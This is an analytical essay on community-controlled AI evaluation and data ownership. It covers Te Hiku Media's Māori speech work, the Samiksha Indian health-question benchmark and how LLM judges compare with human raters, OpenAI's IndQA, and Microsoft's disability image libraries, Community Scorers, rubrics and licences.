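Closed data are also harder to check. Nvidia's Lee reports in *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language* that Te Hiku transcribes Māori with 92 per cent accuracy and speech that mixes Māori with English with 82 per cent. Outsiders cannot confirm these figures because the benchmark is private. The public alternative is FLEURS, a set of recordings of native speakers reading sentences translated from English into 101 languages. *Whisper Small Maori* is a small version of Whisper trained further on FLEURS, and its developer reported a word error rate of about 30 per cent on the FLEURS test portion. But translated sentences read from a script may contain little of the regional speech that Te Hiku's specialists check for, so a good score on FLEURS would not have satisfied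 them.

Refusing outside technology also has drawbacks. Best of AI's *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in colonisation*, a summary of Te Hiku's post on Whisper, reports that the station experimented with training Whisper further on Māori and New Zealand English, which cut its errors significantly. Te Hiku then declined to use the result in production on ethical grounds. Most people who encounter spoken Māori in software will do so on a phone, so Te Hiku expects that it will eventually have to work with the large technology companies.

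The disadvantage of releasing data openly is that a community can't take it back, whereas it can always release closed data later. Te reo Māori has its own schools, radio stations and engineers, so waiting does little harm and the caution seems justified. If a language has only a dozen elderly speakers, they could die before the data is released, and I expect many such communities would do better to release early whatever they don't consider sacred.

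### Smaller datasets and local hosting

*Māori text to speech model spurns Big Tech's values* (2026) describes how the researchers Keegan and Eng built a synthetic Māori voice from less than eight hours of good recordings, although developers usually recommend hundreds. An existing open-source tool supplied pronunciation rules, so the model did not have to learn them. The best of the three systems they tried can run offline on a single machine. A community that can do this does not need to send its recordings to anyone. But outsiders also need less data, and eight hours of clear speech is not hard to find online.

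Te Hiku worked with a university team on a pronunciation coach that gives learners instant feedback, according to the University of Auckland's *Technologies a boost for te reo Māori learning* (2025). Te Hiku's Papa Reo platform is meant to let smaller language communities build speech tools while keeping their data. The IBR's *Teaching the machines to speak* lists Hawaiian and Samoan among the languages it could support.

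Other Māori are trying to recover data that outsiders already hold. Hill (2026), in *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI's grab for Indigenous knowledge*, reports on a workshop that the technologist Amber Craig gave at the Indigenous Tech Summit in November 2026. Craig's community at Papawai Marae, a meeting place in the Wairarapa district, is working out how to recover data about its land and water and host it on that land. Craig expects that technology companies will otherwise sell Māori their own knowledge and genealogies, as Jones feared they would do with the language.

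## Samiksha: health questions for chatbots written by Indian users

Te Hiku collected its own recordings and judged its own models. Few communities have engineers, so outside researchers more often run the test and pay members of the public to help write it. Samiksha, named after a Sanskrit word for careful analysis, is one of the largest projects of this kind. Its partners are Karya, which offers paid digital work to people on low incomes in India; the Collective Intelligence Project, a New York group that wants the public to have a say in how AI develops; and Microsoft Research India. They piloted the method on health questions between June and August 2025. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) describes the results.

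Many medical benchmarks consist of exam questions, and one for Indian languages is a translated medical entrance exam. A chatbot could pass such an exam and still not be able to help someone work out what to do when their mother-in-law disagrees with the doctor.

### Five interviews and 810 questions

The researchers first emailed civil-society organisations that work on health in Indian communities. Five agreed to take part, and four of them already ran a chatbot. The organisations were keen to help but could spare only a few hour-long sessions, so the researchers dropped a plan to have them supply sample questions with model answers, and let them talk about what they knew. One organisation said its chatbot had never become popular because health workers preferred to ask a colleague. Others said women might ask a chatbot questions that they would not ask their families. The researchers drew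 up eight topics from their notes, such as maternal health and care of elderly relatives, and added a ninth for everything else.

Karya then recruited 15 workers, five native speakers each of Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. Each wrote about 50 questions they might ask a doctor, nurse or pharmacist, spread across the topics, and could skip any topic they disliked. Coordinators gave feedback and discouraged questions that sounded like a textbook. The workers wrote 810 questions in total.

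Some of the questions would be hard for an outsider to invent. A Kannada speaker explained that staff at the local public health centre demanded money for treatment, and asked, "If I want to complain about this, what should I do?" A Malayalam speaker had heard from a friend that women who constantly wear jeans, especially at night, are less likely to have children. In one Hindi question, the older women of the house say that a baby should be breastfed immediately after birth, but the hospital doctors prevent it. The World Health Organization recommends starting within an hour, which supports the older women. An outsider writing a question about family elders and modern medicine would probably have made the elders wrong.

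The workers wrote these questions on request, and Hamna and colleagues acknowledge that this affected what they wrote. An example about snakebite prompted several questions about rat bites. The questions also tended to be less urgent than those people ask when they are ill. To get closer to real use, workers translated and adapted another 260 questions from a working chatbot's logs into each language. Many made little sense outside the original conversation. Others, such as "how to take the shadow pill", needed specialist knowledge. That question probably refers to Chhaya, an Indian contraceptive whose name means shadow. The researchers left all 260 out of the evaluation, so the scores are based only on questions that workers wrote for the project.

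### How people and models scored the answers

Three models answered the 810 questions: Qwen3 from the Chinese company Alibaba, Llama 3.1 from Meta, and Sarvam-M from the Indian company Sarvam AI. The researchers did not write a set of correct answers because they thought it would take too much expert time and that many of the questions had no single right answer.

Twenty-three workers, 12 of whom had also written questions, rated the answers. They marked each answer "yes", "somewhat" or "no" on clarity and fluency, helpfulness and relevance, apparent accuracy, and completeness without padding, and recorded a voice note to explain each mark. In a separate task, they saw two answers side by side and chose the one they preferred, this time with no guidance on what made an answer good. Two LLM judges, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Sarvam-M itself, did the same tasks.

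On average, the workers rated Qwen3 highest, Sarvam-M close behind and Llama lowest. The LLM judges' average scores put the models in broadly the same order but were much higher, with most answers getting close to full marks. In the side-by-side comparisons, GPT-4o ranked Sarvam-M above Qwen3, while the workers and Sarvam-M, acting as a judge, ranked Qwen3 above Sarvam-M.

On individual answers, each judge's scores correlated very weakly with the workers' scores (about 0.13), accounting for less than 2 per cent of the variation in the workers' scores. The two judges' scores correlated more strongly with each other (about 0.40). On helpfulness, the correlation between Sarvam-M's scores and the workers' was 0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero.

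### Could a model replace the raters?

A developer could not have learned from either judge whether Indian users would like a particular answer. The judges' agreement on these questions mostly reflected tastes that the workers did not share, but a developer might mistake it for a sign that both judges were right.

The correlation of 0.13 probably makes the judges look somewhat worse than they were. When a judge gives nearly every answer full marks, its scores vary too little to correlate strongly with anyone else's. The human scores also contain noise. Hamna and colleagues treat the wider spread of the human scores as a sign of finer judgement, and some of it surely was, since workers marked answers down for missing information and subtle errors that the judges overlooked. But people who interpret "somewhat" differently will also produce a wide spread. The pilot paper does not report how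 closely two workers agreed about the same answer. If their scores correlated at only 0.2, a judge at 0.13 would match a worker's scores nearly as well as another worker would.

These data also can't show who was right about the medicine. The raters were not clinicians, and they said in feedback surveys that accuracy was hard to assess. If a judge disagrees with them about whether a dengue patient should eat papaya leaves, either the judge or the raters could be wrong.

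Both judges are also old by late-2026 standards, and newer models may be better at predicting what users want. A developer can check this only by comparing the newer models' judgments with more human ratings, so some human raters are still needed. Hamna and colleagues suggest that LLM judges do the bulk ranking while people check the riskiest cases. That seems sensible for testing hundreds of models, provided that someone other than the judge decides which cases are risky.

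Even a model judge that predicted the workers' ratings perfectly would replace only their labour. In participatory action research (PAR), people should also have a say in what the test measures and what happens afterwards, and the judge would not give them one.

The pilot did not test the first prediction, that a community's own test will match its judgement better than an outsider's test. The workers and the LLM judges scored answers to the same questions, so the pilot compared raters rather than tests. To compare tests, researchers could run the same models on Samiksha and, for example, the translated entrance exam. Speakers who had written neither test would then use the models for their own health questions, and the researchers would check which test better predicted their preferences. This would require more than three models, because two different tests could easily rank three models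 in the same order.

### Who made the decisions

The workers had real influence over the questions and seem to have gained some confidence. According to Hamna and colleagues, they gave more critical feedback once they understood that they were the evaluators and that nobody was evaluating them. Tandon's farmers in Rajasthan were similarly hesitant, opening every discussion by saying they knew nothing.

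The organisations had much less influence over the scoring. They had told the researchers that a good answer should first ask for missing details, because people often leave things out. They also wanted a reassuring, non-prescriptive tone and advice that took account of the user's family and social circumstances. The four criteria reflect little of this and could have come from almost any chatbot evaluation. The researchers explain that they were testing single answers with no follow-up, and that non-experts had to be able to apply the criteria. These reasons are practical, but the first resulted from the researchers' own design. In the talk *Towards Representative, Trustworthy and Scalable Multilingual, Multi-cultural Evaluation*, Sitaram, one of the Microsoft researchers, describes the criteria as provided by the organisations and "expanded by us", though "condensed" would be more accurate.

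The organisations did not always agree. One preferred reassuring answers, even slightly optimistic ones, as long as they sent the user to a nearby clinic, while another wanted complete facts with references. Community health workers reportedly liked short answers, and patients liked longer ones. The researchers combined these views into one scoring guide, so the results do not show the disagreement. Under a rule like Kahnawake's, they could have scored the models both ways and published both tables.

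The organisations were on the consultation rung of Arnstein's ladder. They could not insist on a criterion, and the paper does not describe them approving the final version. The researchers plan to let organisations review topics, questions and scoring guides, which would be an improvement if the researchers had to act on the feedback.

Karya paid workers 10 rupees for each question and 20 for each rating task, so a worker who wrote a full set of 54 questions earned 540 rupees, or about $6. The organisations received nothing, much like the unpaid community members in health research, but they had their own chatbots to improve, which may be why they took part. Of the 15 question writers, 12 came back to rate answers although they had no say in the design. This fits the objection, raised against the fifth prediction, that people will keep supplying data for money alone.

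The workers were also a narrow group. All were between 19 and 36 and used chatbots regularly, and 14 of the 15 had gone beyond high school. They could write about an elderly father's salt intake only from the experience of cooking for him. The organisations' representatives warned that their own views were no substitute for those of actual users.

### Who holds the questions

Neither the pilot paper nor the later report on the expanded project says who owns the questions and ratings, what licence covers them, or whether a contributor can withdraw a question or veto a use. The pilot paper's open licence covers the article, not the data. Karya's *End of The Year 2025* describes a code of conduct on fair pay, informed consent, complaints and transparency. These protect workers during the work, but a veto would have to last as long as anyone used the data. Karya has said in the past that it pays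 workers royalties when it resells their data, but neither Samiksha paper mentions royalties.

In practice the partners appear to hold the data. For the expanded project they mostly tested models they could run on their own machines, so that the questions would not leak to developers. Sitaram likewise advises against releasing a benchmark if people will base important decisions on its results. Withholding the questions is good practice for a held-out test, but it makes the organisations and workers depend on the partners for access. Publishing everything would give them access, but it would also let every developer train on their questions. Either way, the contributors have no formal means of stopping a use they dislike.

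The organisers do discuss ownership, and Collective Intelligence Project's *The Road to the India AI Impact Summit* describes civil-society groups that want "evaluation methods they can own, adapt, and use together". Anyone can copy a method from a published paper, but in Fals Borda's research the peasants were supposed to own the findings. Karya presented Samiksha's findings at an official event in December 2025, ahead of a government summit on AI, and the partners put the rankings online. The results are therefore available to people who read about language models, but they probably don't reach the person asking how to complain about the health centre.

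### Eleven languages and a dispute over GPT-5

The expanded version is far larger. *Samiksha*, by Bhat, Hamna and colleagues, analyses 23,785 questions about health, law, education and finance, written in ten Indian languages and Indian English. The Collective Intelligence Project reports more than 25,000 questions in six domains, which also include agriculture and culture. The researchers interviewed 14 organisations, again without paying them. Workers made about 150,000 assessments and rated 14 models. One of the models, Phi-4, came from Microsoft, which helped design the test.

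The scoring guide changed too. Workers now ticked specific faults, such as bad grammar or missing details. They had struggled to judge accuracy, so the researchers asked instead whether they would trust the answer. That question is easier to answer, but it doesn't measure accuracy, and a fluent answer with the wrong dose in it may score well. The researchers also asked whether an answer showed an understanding of the user's local context, which was much closer to what the health organisations had originally wanted. The pilot had left out this kind of judgement, but models differed most on it, although the gap between the best and worst was only 0.30 points on a three-point scale.

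Local raters caught some errors that an outsider could easily have missed. When asked in Bengali about paying an electricity bill online, a model recommended payment services used in Bangladesh. In a later workshop, an organisation from Nagaland, in north-east India, said models kept steering young people towards careers in technology when many there wanted to move to a city and train in beauty and spa work. Health experts said a chatbot should never suggest yoga or a home remedy alongside advice to see a doctor urgently, because a frightened person will choose the remedy. These workshops took place after the benchmark was built, so the experts' advice could improve only later versions.

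LLM judges again disagreed with people. Bhat and colleagues report a Kendall's tau of 0.27, where 1 means two rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. If this compares rankings of the 14 models, as it appears to, people and judges ordered about 64 per cent of pairs the same way, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. OpenAI's GPT-5 came first with the judges and last with the workers. Showing a judge examples of the workers' ratings improved agreement, and one judge then moved GPT-5 from first place to sixth.

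Bhat and colleagues call this disagreement the "GPT-5 paradox" and suspect that LLM judges favour a style that people dislike. They find GPT-5's answers wordy and full of jargon. But the same population of workers that ranked GPT-5 last of the 14 when scoring single answers ranked it second, behind Google's Gemma, when comparing two answers side by side. One possible reason is that half of the single-answer score comes from counting faults, including excessive length, so a long answer can lose marks and still be the one people prefer. Until the researchers explain the difference, it is unclear which human ranking a judge should match, and GPT-5's last place is weak evidence that the LLM judges were wrong about it.

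### Working with Anthropic

In February 2026 Anthropic announced that it was working with Karya and the Collective Intelligence Project on tests of how well models handle Indian agriculture and law. Experts from Indian non-profits, including Digital Green and Adalat AI, are helping to build the tests. According to NDTV, Karya has since run a pilot in which native speakers and specialists evaluated Anthropic's Claude models on farming questions.

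Anthropic says that the work will inform its future models and that it intends to make the tests public. This gives the people who wrote the questions a more direct route to a better chatbot than a conference paper would. It also gives Anthropic a role in making a test of its own models. Adalat AI has an interest in the outcome too, since Anthropic supports its legal helpline, which runs on Claude. Karya's clients and partners also include OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft Research. These ties don't mean that the results are biased, but an organisation that depends on developers for work may find it awkward to publish a very bad score.

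### IndQA: experts writing for the company they test

OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025) describes a benchmark of 2,278 questions in 12 languages, including Hinglish, the everyday mixture of Hindi and English. The questions cover ten areas of Indian culture, from food to religion. The 261 experts who wrote and reviewed them include a Telugu screenwriter, a chess grandmaster and a professor who studies the temples of Odisha.

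For each IndQA question, experts wrote an ideal answer and a weighted list of points that a good answer should include or avoid. A model then checks each answer against the list. This is a narrower task than having an LLM make an open-ended judgment, so Samiksha's poor correlations do not show that IndQA's grader is unreliable. But OpenAI's announcement does not report how often the grader agrees with the experts.

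| Decision | Samiksha pilot | IndQA |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of the test | Research partners, with topics from the organisations | OpenAI |
| Writing the questions | Paid workers | Experts found through partners |
| Selecting the questions | Karya's coordinators | Failure by OpenAI's models, with peer review by experts |
| Scoring criteria | Researchers, after interviews | Experts, for each question |
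| Scoring the answers | Workers, with LLM judges as a comparison | A model |

OpenAI's IndQA gave its contributors more power in one respect, because its experts decided what counted as a good answer to their questions, whereas Samiksha's workers applied criteria that researchers had written. But OpenAI kept a question only if most of its strongest models at the time had failed it. This leaves room to measure progress, which a developer needs. A community might care more about a common question that models usually get right, because it would want to know if a new model started getting that question wrong.

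OpenAI notes that this selection could put its own models at a disadvantage to competitors' models, so the test is better for tracking one company's progress than for choosing between companies. The announcement thanks the experts but does not mention their pay, their rights to the questions or any say in how the questions are later used. By PAR's standards, they are consultants with unusual freedom in setting the marking scheme.

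### Does participation scale?

A company may release one model to hundreds of millions of people, while a good discussion with a community needs a room, a shared language and several evenings. Meg Young and colleagues examined this mismatch in *Participation versus scale* (2024). In *Participation in the age of foundation models* (2024), Harini Suresh and colleagues argued that affected communities cannot meaningfully shape a model meant for every use, because there are too many communities and the model has no particular use for them to discuss.

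Young and colleagues point out that commercial AI grew large through investment, and that participation would need investment of its own. Suresh and colleagues propose working within a single field, such as clinical care or finance, where people can name specific harms and agree on rules that many products then use. Samiksha is close to this in practice, since a Kannada speaker was asked what she would say to a pharmacist rather than what values an AI system should have.

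Wages need not be an obstacle to this kind of work. At the pilot's rates, writing 23,785 questions and making 150,000 assessments would cost about 3.2 million rupees (less than $40,000) before training and coordination, a small amount for a company that trains large models. The Collective Intelligence Project says that Brazil, Uganda and Sri Lanka are interested in repeating the method, and that Sri Lanka has already tried a small version.

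However, it was mostly the data work that grew. Between the pilot and the expanded version, the number of questions rose about 29-fold, while the number of organisations consulted nearly tripled, and each organisation still gave only a little time. A project can keep adding languages this way while communities make the same share of the decisions or a smaller one. The reply to the objection is therefore convincing for tests that communities help to write, but much less so for tests they control.

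Rating answers is harder to scale than writing questions. A good question about tuberculosis can be reused for years if it stays out of training data, but every new model gives new answers that somebody has to judge. Companies now release models every few weeks, so evaluators will be most tempted to use an LLM for judging, the part of the work where Samiksha found LLMs least reliable. A community with limited time might do best to spend it on the questions and the scoring guide, and then rate only a sample, chosen by its own members, of each new model's answers.

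## Disability organisations that define, score and license their own image data

The organisations in Samiksha could suggest what a good answer about health should contain, but researchers wrote the scoring guide. In a separate Microsoft Research project, three disability organisations decided for themselves what counts as a good picture. *Engaging Communities Meaningfully in Defining Disability Representation for AI Image Generation* (Thieme, Marques and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that AI image generators tend to show disabled people as sad, lonely or inactive, and to make a wheelchair or cane more prominent than its user. Automatic measures of image quality often miss such faults, and some give good scores to pictures that wrongly show a braille display as a sheet of paper.

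Two of the organisations are Kenyan. Kilimanjaro Blind Trust Africa works with more than 3,000 learners with vision impairments, and the Short Stature Society of Kenya has over 600 members. The third, Little People of America, has over 7,500 members. Each organisation's project lead spent three days a week on the work for three months, and each organisation received money for its time. Microsoft chose dwarfism and blindness and low vision after its reviewers checked images from 662 prompts about ten types of disability and found higher rates of faults for these.

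Thieme and colleagues recruited organisations because these have a defined membership and existing ways of settling disagreements. The researchers also didn't want to assume that blind people in Kenya and the United States would choose the same pictures. Most groups described in AI tests have no organisation with a defined membership and a way to settle disagreements.

### Choosing 400 photographs

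Each lead began by picking about ten photographs that represented the community well and explaining why. The researchers started with pictures because questions about values had produced vague answers about independence and diversity when they tried the exercise on colleagues. The lead for the blind organisation chose two girls in school uniform using digital braille devices, with bulky braille books on the shelves behind them, partly to counter the belief that educating such girls is pointless. The lead for the Kenyan short-stature society chose three footballers in the middle of a game.

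The American lead wanted some of the pictures to show strangers staring at people with dwarfism, because that still happens and members would recognise it. An outsider trying to be respectful would probably have left the staring out.

The leads then reduced their choices to a few themes and consulted their members. The blind organisation held a workshop with 16 people, followed by visits to schools in towns and villages, where more than 50 members helped to produce and review photographs. Finally, each lead assembled a Community Library of 400 photographs, wrote down why each one was a good representation, and drew boxes around up to five important people, animals or objects in it. OpenAI's GPT-4o turned the explanations into prompts for image generators.

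The organisations chose the themes and photographs, and the researchers chose the structure. Each library needed roughly the same number of pictures in every sub-theme, because a model trained on it might otherwise be biased towards whatever appeared most often. This rule is technically sensible but could conflict with a community's priorities. An organisation that cared far more about schooling than sport would still need to fill both categories.

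### From ratings to a scoring model

A library defines what a community wants. To measure whether image generators provide it, the researchers built Community Scorers, described in *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026). They gave 100 prompts from each library to three image generators, from Google, OpenAI and Stability AI. The lead rated the resulting images, about 300 per community, from 1 (very poor) to 5 (very good).

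The leads gave one overall mark per image because other methods had worked badly. They struggled to say whether a picture that made an adult look like a child was worse than one that left out the disability. They also found it hard to mark representation separately from image quality. Using a single mark also meant that the researchers did not have to decide which qualities mattered.

The researchers then trained a separate scorer for each community. They adjusted Phi-4-Multimodal, a fairly small Microsoft model that accepts text and images, to predict the lead's mark from an image and its prompt. They used 70 per cent of the ratings for training and the rest to select the best version. Training needed little computing, taking between two and three and a half hours on a single graphics processor. A developer could use such a scorer as a reward model, but the researchers have tested it only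 for scoring and filtering.

For the final test, the researchers wrote 40 new prompts for the blind organisation and 40 for the two dwarfism organisations to share. They generated images with the same three systems, and the same leads rated between 90 and 120 images each. Some of the prompts reflect the background of the researchers who wrote them. For example, the Kenyan blind organisation's lead had to judge pictures of "A blind cowboy riding on the plain" and of a piano tuner going to work with a guide dog.

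### What the scorers got right

The main measure of success was Kendall's tau, which the larger Samiksha study also used to compare rankings. Suppose the lead ranks four images A, B, C, D from best to worst, and the scorer ranks them A, C, B, D. They order five of the six pairs the same way and disagree only about B and C. Tau is the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements, divided by the number of pairs, so here it is (5 − 1) ÷ 6, or about 0.67. Opposite rankings give −1.

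| Measure | Kenya, vision impairment | Kenya, short stature | US, dwarfism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community Scorer | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| LLaVAScore | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| CAIRE | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| HPSv2 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| CLIPScore | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| VQ2 | 0.00 | −0.09 | 0.09 |
| Phi-4 without the extra training | −0.05 | −0.06 | 0.00 |

CLIPScore and LLaVAScore estimate how well an image matches its prompt, and HPSv2 predicts which images people in general find attractive. CAIRE and VQ2 are meant to account for culture. If there were no ties, a tau of 0.50 would mean the scorer and the lead ordered 75 per cent of pairs the same way, and 0.22 would mean 61 per cent. A five-point scale produces many ties, so these percentages are rough.

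The scorers clearly beat the untrained version of Phi-4 in all three communities. Their advantage over LLaVAScore, the strongest existing measure overall, was less certain. The probabilities of a difference at least as large arising by chance were 0.19, 0.08 and 0.03. Because the researchers made three comparisons, they required a value below about 0.017, and none met it. The claim in the paper's abstract of significantly better alignment than other widely used metrics is therefore too strong. But all three differences favoured the scorers, and a test with about a hundred images per community could easily miss a real improvement.

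A more basic problem with the scores is that the researchers deliberately chose generators of varying quality and used the same three for training and testing. A scorer could therefore partly match the lead's ratings just by recognising the worst generator's style, without learning anything about Kenya or dwarfism. Separate results for each generator would show how much this matters. It would also be useful to test the American scorer on the Kenyan short-stature lead's ratings. If it did as well as the Kenyan scorer, separate scorers for the two communities would be hard to justify.

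The researchers also simulated a filter that shows users only images with a predicted mark of 4 or 5. The untrained model let through 95 to 100 per cent of images, whether or not the lead had liked them. The Community Scorers let through 20 to 50 per cent of the images the lead had marked 1 or 2, and 69 to 90 per cent of those marked 4 or 5. A user would see far fewer bad images but lose up to 31 per cent of the good ones. That seems a fair exchange when generating another image is easy. However, the untrained model is a weak baseline because it rejects almost nothing, and the researchers do not report how LLaVAScore would have done.

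The filter might also fail on the most offensive images. Before the leads rated anything, disability experts removed sexual or violent images and others they considered demeaning, such as people with dwarfism drawn as elves. This spared the leads an unpleasant task, but it gave the scorers little chance to learn from such images.

### Can one lead speak for a community?

In each community, one person supplied both the ratings that trained the scorer and the ratings that tested it. The results therefore show how well a model can predict that person's judgement, but not whether other members would agree, so they do not test the first prediction.

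The researchers deliberately chose the lead as the only rater. They treat the lead as someone with authority to speak for the group, not as a sample of its opinions, and argue that the lead earned this authority through months of consultation. Using one rater is also likely to produce more consistent ratings than using several, and it takes up less of the community's time.

This argument supports the library better than the ratings, because members could look at the photographs and object, but each lead rated the generated images alone. The leads had volunteered for the role, and their standing varied. The Kenyan short-stature lead had helped found the society and had been there for 12 years, while the American lead was an administrative manager who had been in the organisation for a year and a half. Two of the three leads had the disability in question.

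Even an established organisation can misjudge its members' views. During the Black Lives Matter protests, the American organisation's leaders expressed support for the movement. Some members objected to belonging to an organisation that took such positions, and the dispute led to formal complaints and periods of probation, some of which were only ending five years later. Members will probably care less about how a generated picture of a chef is scored, but pictures of medical treatment or of people using wheelchairs could also divide them.

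The leads' judgement also changed. The blind organisation's lead rated some images again six months later. Agreement between the two sets of marks was 0.54 on weighted kappa, a measure on which 1 is perfect agreement and large disagreements count more than small ones. The scorer's agreement with that lead was 0.24. The lead was often stricter the second time, noticing an implausible device or a blindfold missed earlier. A scorer trained on the earlier marks would keep approving such pictures until somebody retrained it.

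The researchers treat 0.54 as a guide to the best a scorer could achieve and call it human–human agreement, although it measures one person's agreement with themselves. Asking twenty other members to rate the hundred or so test images would be more informative. If they agreed with the lead about as often as with one another, one lead would be enough. Otherwise, the scorer would make one person's opinions look like a community standard.

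### Written rubrics

People can also turn their preferences into explicit rules that others can read and dispute. In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026) held hour-long online workshops with 27 people: ten blind or low-vision people in the United Kingdom, and nine people from Tamil Nadu and eight from Kerala, both states in India. Participants in the United Kingdom received £75 and those in India received 500 rupees (roughly £5).

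Each group discussed two objects that matter to it. The British group discussed a guide cane and a braille notetaker, an electronic device for reading and writing in braille. The Tamil Nadu group discussed a drum and a board game, and the Kerala group discussed a white-and-gold saree and a racing boat. Participants considered real and AI-generated pictures of each object, with spoken descriptions for those who needed them, and explained which pictures were fit to represent the object to the public.

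The researchers condensed the answers into a rubric of yes-or-no criteria for each object. A guide cane, for example, must be a long stick with white sections and a tip, and must not have a crooked handle or look like a candy cane. A picture passes only if it meets every criterion.

When the researchers asked GPT-4o to write its own rubrics, it required a braille notetaker to have a display for visual feedback, which is no use to a blind person. A model with better knowledge of notetakers would avoid that mistake, but even one with perfect knowledge could not make the choices behind some of the participants' criteria. For example, notetakers come with either an ordinary keyboard or a braille one, and blind participants wanted pictures to show the braille version because it emphasises reading by touch and supports their campaign for public spending on accessible technology.

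Johnson and colleagues then asked GPT-4o to apply the rubrics to 50 new images of each object. It agreed with a researcher on 78 to 88 per cent of the images, depending on the object. But most of the images were bad, so for five of the six objects, rejecting every image would have matched the researcher at least as often as GPT-4o did. The researcher passed only 10 per cent of the drums, for instance, so rejecting them all would have produced 90 per cent agreement, compared with GPT-4o's 84. The model did clearly better only on guide canes, of which the researcher passed 40 per cent.

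GPT-4o agreed with the researcher 98 per cent of the time on whether a cane was white, but 39 per cent of the time on whether a braille character had a valid arrangement of dots. A newer model could judge images using the same rubrics, whereas moving a Community Scorer to a newer model would require new training.

The participants disagreed about a third of the workshop pictures. Some accepted red reflective tape on a guide cane and others did not, so the researchers left it out of the rubric. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that discarding contested criteria can reproduce the dominant view. If a single lead decided, the disagreement would also disappear, but the lead's opinion of the tape would become part of the standard.

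A rubric lets members see the standard, whereas a Community Scorer returns only a number. If a picture of a drum fails because the black circle on its head is missing, a drummer can check both the picture and the rule. But a rubric for one object cannot easily judge a whole scene. The blind organisation's lead would give a high mark to a picture of a learner with both hands properly on a device, among sighted classmates in a Kenyan classroom, even if the device was slightly wrong, while a strict checklist for the device would reject the picture.

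The rubric study gave participants less power than the library project. Johnson and colleagues call it consultation, Arnstein's term, because participants attended one-time workshops and researchers decided which criteria to keep. Members of an organisation could write and vote on a rubric themselves, then have their lead rate whole images. That would take more of their time but leave a record of what they had agreed.

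### Three licences

Anyone who gets hold of a library could use its photographs to train a model, illustrate an advertisement or make a joke. *Terms of Care* (Choksi, Huda and colleagues, 2026) describes how the same three leads designed licences to control these uses. The researchers interviewed each lead, taught all three the basics of copyright in a 90-minute webinar, and then took each through a worksheet in an hour-long session.

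The worksheet offered two standard licences from the non-profit Creative Commons. Under CC0, creators give up all rights to their work. CC BY-SA lets anyone copy and adapt the work, even for profit, if they credit the source and share their adaptations on the same terms. All three leads chose CC BY-SA, which they associated with community ownership and control. They then added permitted uses, bans and statements of values.

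The blind people's organisation allowed research and AI training but prohibited altering the photographs. Its lead particularly opposed putting pictures of children on social media, because people had turned images of disabled people into jokes and memes. The Kenyan short-stature society was more open. Its lead was comfortable with use in the media and AI development, and considered allowing some commercial use, but banned surveillance, discriminatory profiling and attempts to identify the people shown.

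The American organisation was the strictest. It barred the media and for-profit companies, along with all pharmaceutical and entertainment uses. Drug marketers had long asked for its materials to promote treatments for dwarfism, and it had always refused. In its licence, the organisation explains that "we do not wish to be altered or changed". The entertainment ban includes wrestling and circus acts.

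The pharmaceutical ban also covers medical research, which some people with dwarfism may want, just as some Havasupai families might have wanted the schizophrenia study. Those people with dwarfism probably lose little from the ban, because drug researchers have little need for photographs chosen to train an image generator.

The leads doubted that anyone would obey the terms. The organisations would post their libraries on the website Hugging Face, and the blind organisation's lead asked whether the terms were "just suggestions in the hope" that users would respect them. The same lead also asked, "Does Hugging Face take responsibility for monitoring use?" The American lead was somewhat reassured that the site's users already know about licences, and hoped a typical user "isn't just the average person off the street". Most AI developers do know about licences, but that doesn't mean they will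 obey them, and a small charity has no practical way to discover what a stranger has trained on its photographs.

### Whether Creative Commons allows added bans

Better monitoring would not solve a legal problem with the licences. Creative Commons lets people modify its licences only if they stop calling the result a Creative Commons licence. Standard CC BY-SA allows commercial use by any industry. If an organisation labels its photographs CC BY-SA and lists its bans alongside, a drug company could argue that the label already gave it permission. A court might still enforce the bans as a separate contract against someone who had accepted them before downloading, but the organisation could not count on it.

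The blind organisation's ban on alteration conflicts with CC BY-SA, which allows adaptation. Other Creative Commons licences forbid commercial use or the sharing of altered versions, and these would have suited some of the leads' wishes better, but the worksheet did not offer them. An organisation that wants to ban use by one industry needs its own licence, such as Te Hiku Media's Kaitiakitanga licence.

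Little People of America later made a different choice for its library, *LPA-In-AI*. On the library's page, it says the licence is CC BY-ND, which forbids sharing altered versions, and that this licence does not permit pharmaceutical or entertainment uses. The second claim is wrong, because CC BY-ND would let a drug company print an unaltered photograph in a brochure as long as it gave credit. The people in the photograph might be able to object under privacy or publicity law, since Creative Commons licences do not give away their rights, but the organisation could not use the licence to stop the company.

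The mistake may do little harm, because the organisation does not offer the photographs to the public. Anyone other than Microsoft must apply to the organisation's board, which can require a proper contract before handing over any files. The organisation therefore protects the photographs better by holding the files than through the licence, which fits the third prediction.

### Agreeing to release before designing a licence

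Each organisation signed a contract at the start that called for the open release of its finished dataset. The leads designed the licences afterwards, so the worksheet covered the terms of an open release and had no option for keeping the photographs private.

This is the wrong order by the standards of participatory action research, because whether outsiders get the data at all is one of the first things a community would want to settle. The leads also learned only later what open release involved. The blind organisation's lead had difficulty telling copying from remixing, and found the examples of how people might manipulate the images "eye-opening". An organisation that agrees to open release before learning what it involves gives poorly informed consent.

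In Microsoft's defence, the organisations knew about the request when they signed, and they were paid for the work. Open release also served their purpose, because other companies' image generators are unlikely to improve if only Microsoft can use the photographs. A project with no plan for its data until every organisation had finished deliberating might never have been funded. But Microsoft could easily have asked for a library and left the decision about release until after the webinar.

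The request evidently did not settle how the libraries would be shared. According to Microsoft's *A new approach to AI data puts communities in charge*, the community owns its library through the organisation and decides whether and how to share it. Little People of America limited its library to the Microsoft project. This gives a board, rather than a single lead, real control over new users. The Short Stature Society of Kenya released its library under CC BY-SA, with conditions that users must accept before downloading.

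The organisations' control over what Microsoft derived from the libraries is less clear. The researchers say they are releasing the leads' ratings with the AI-generated images and the prompts, which come from the libraries. They do not say who owns the ratings or the scorers, or whether an organisation could withdraw either. If Little People of America's board changed its mind about the project, it could close its page to everyone, but Microsoft's scorer would still contain what it had learned.

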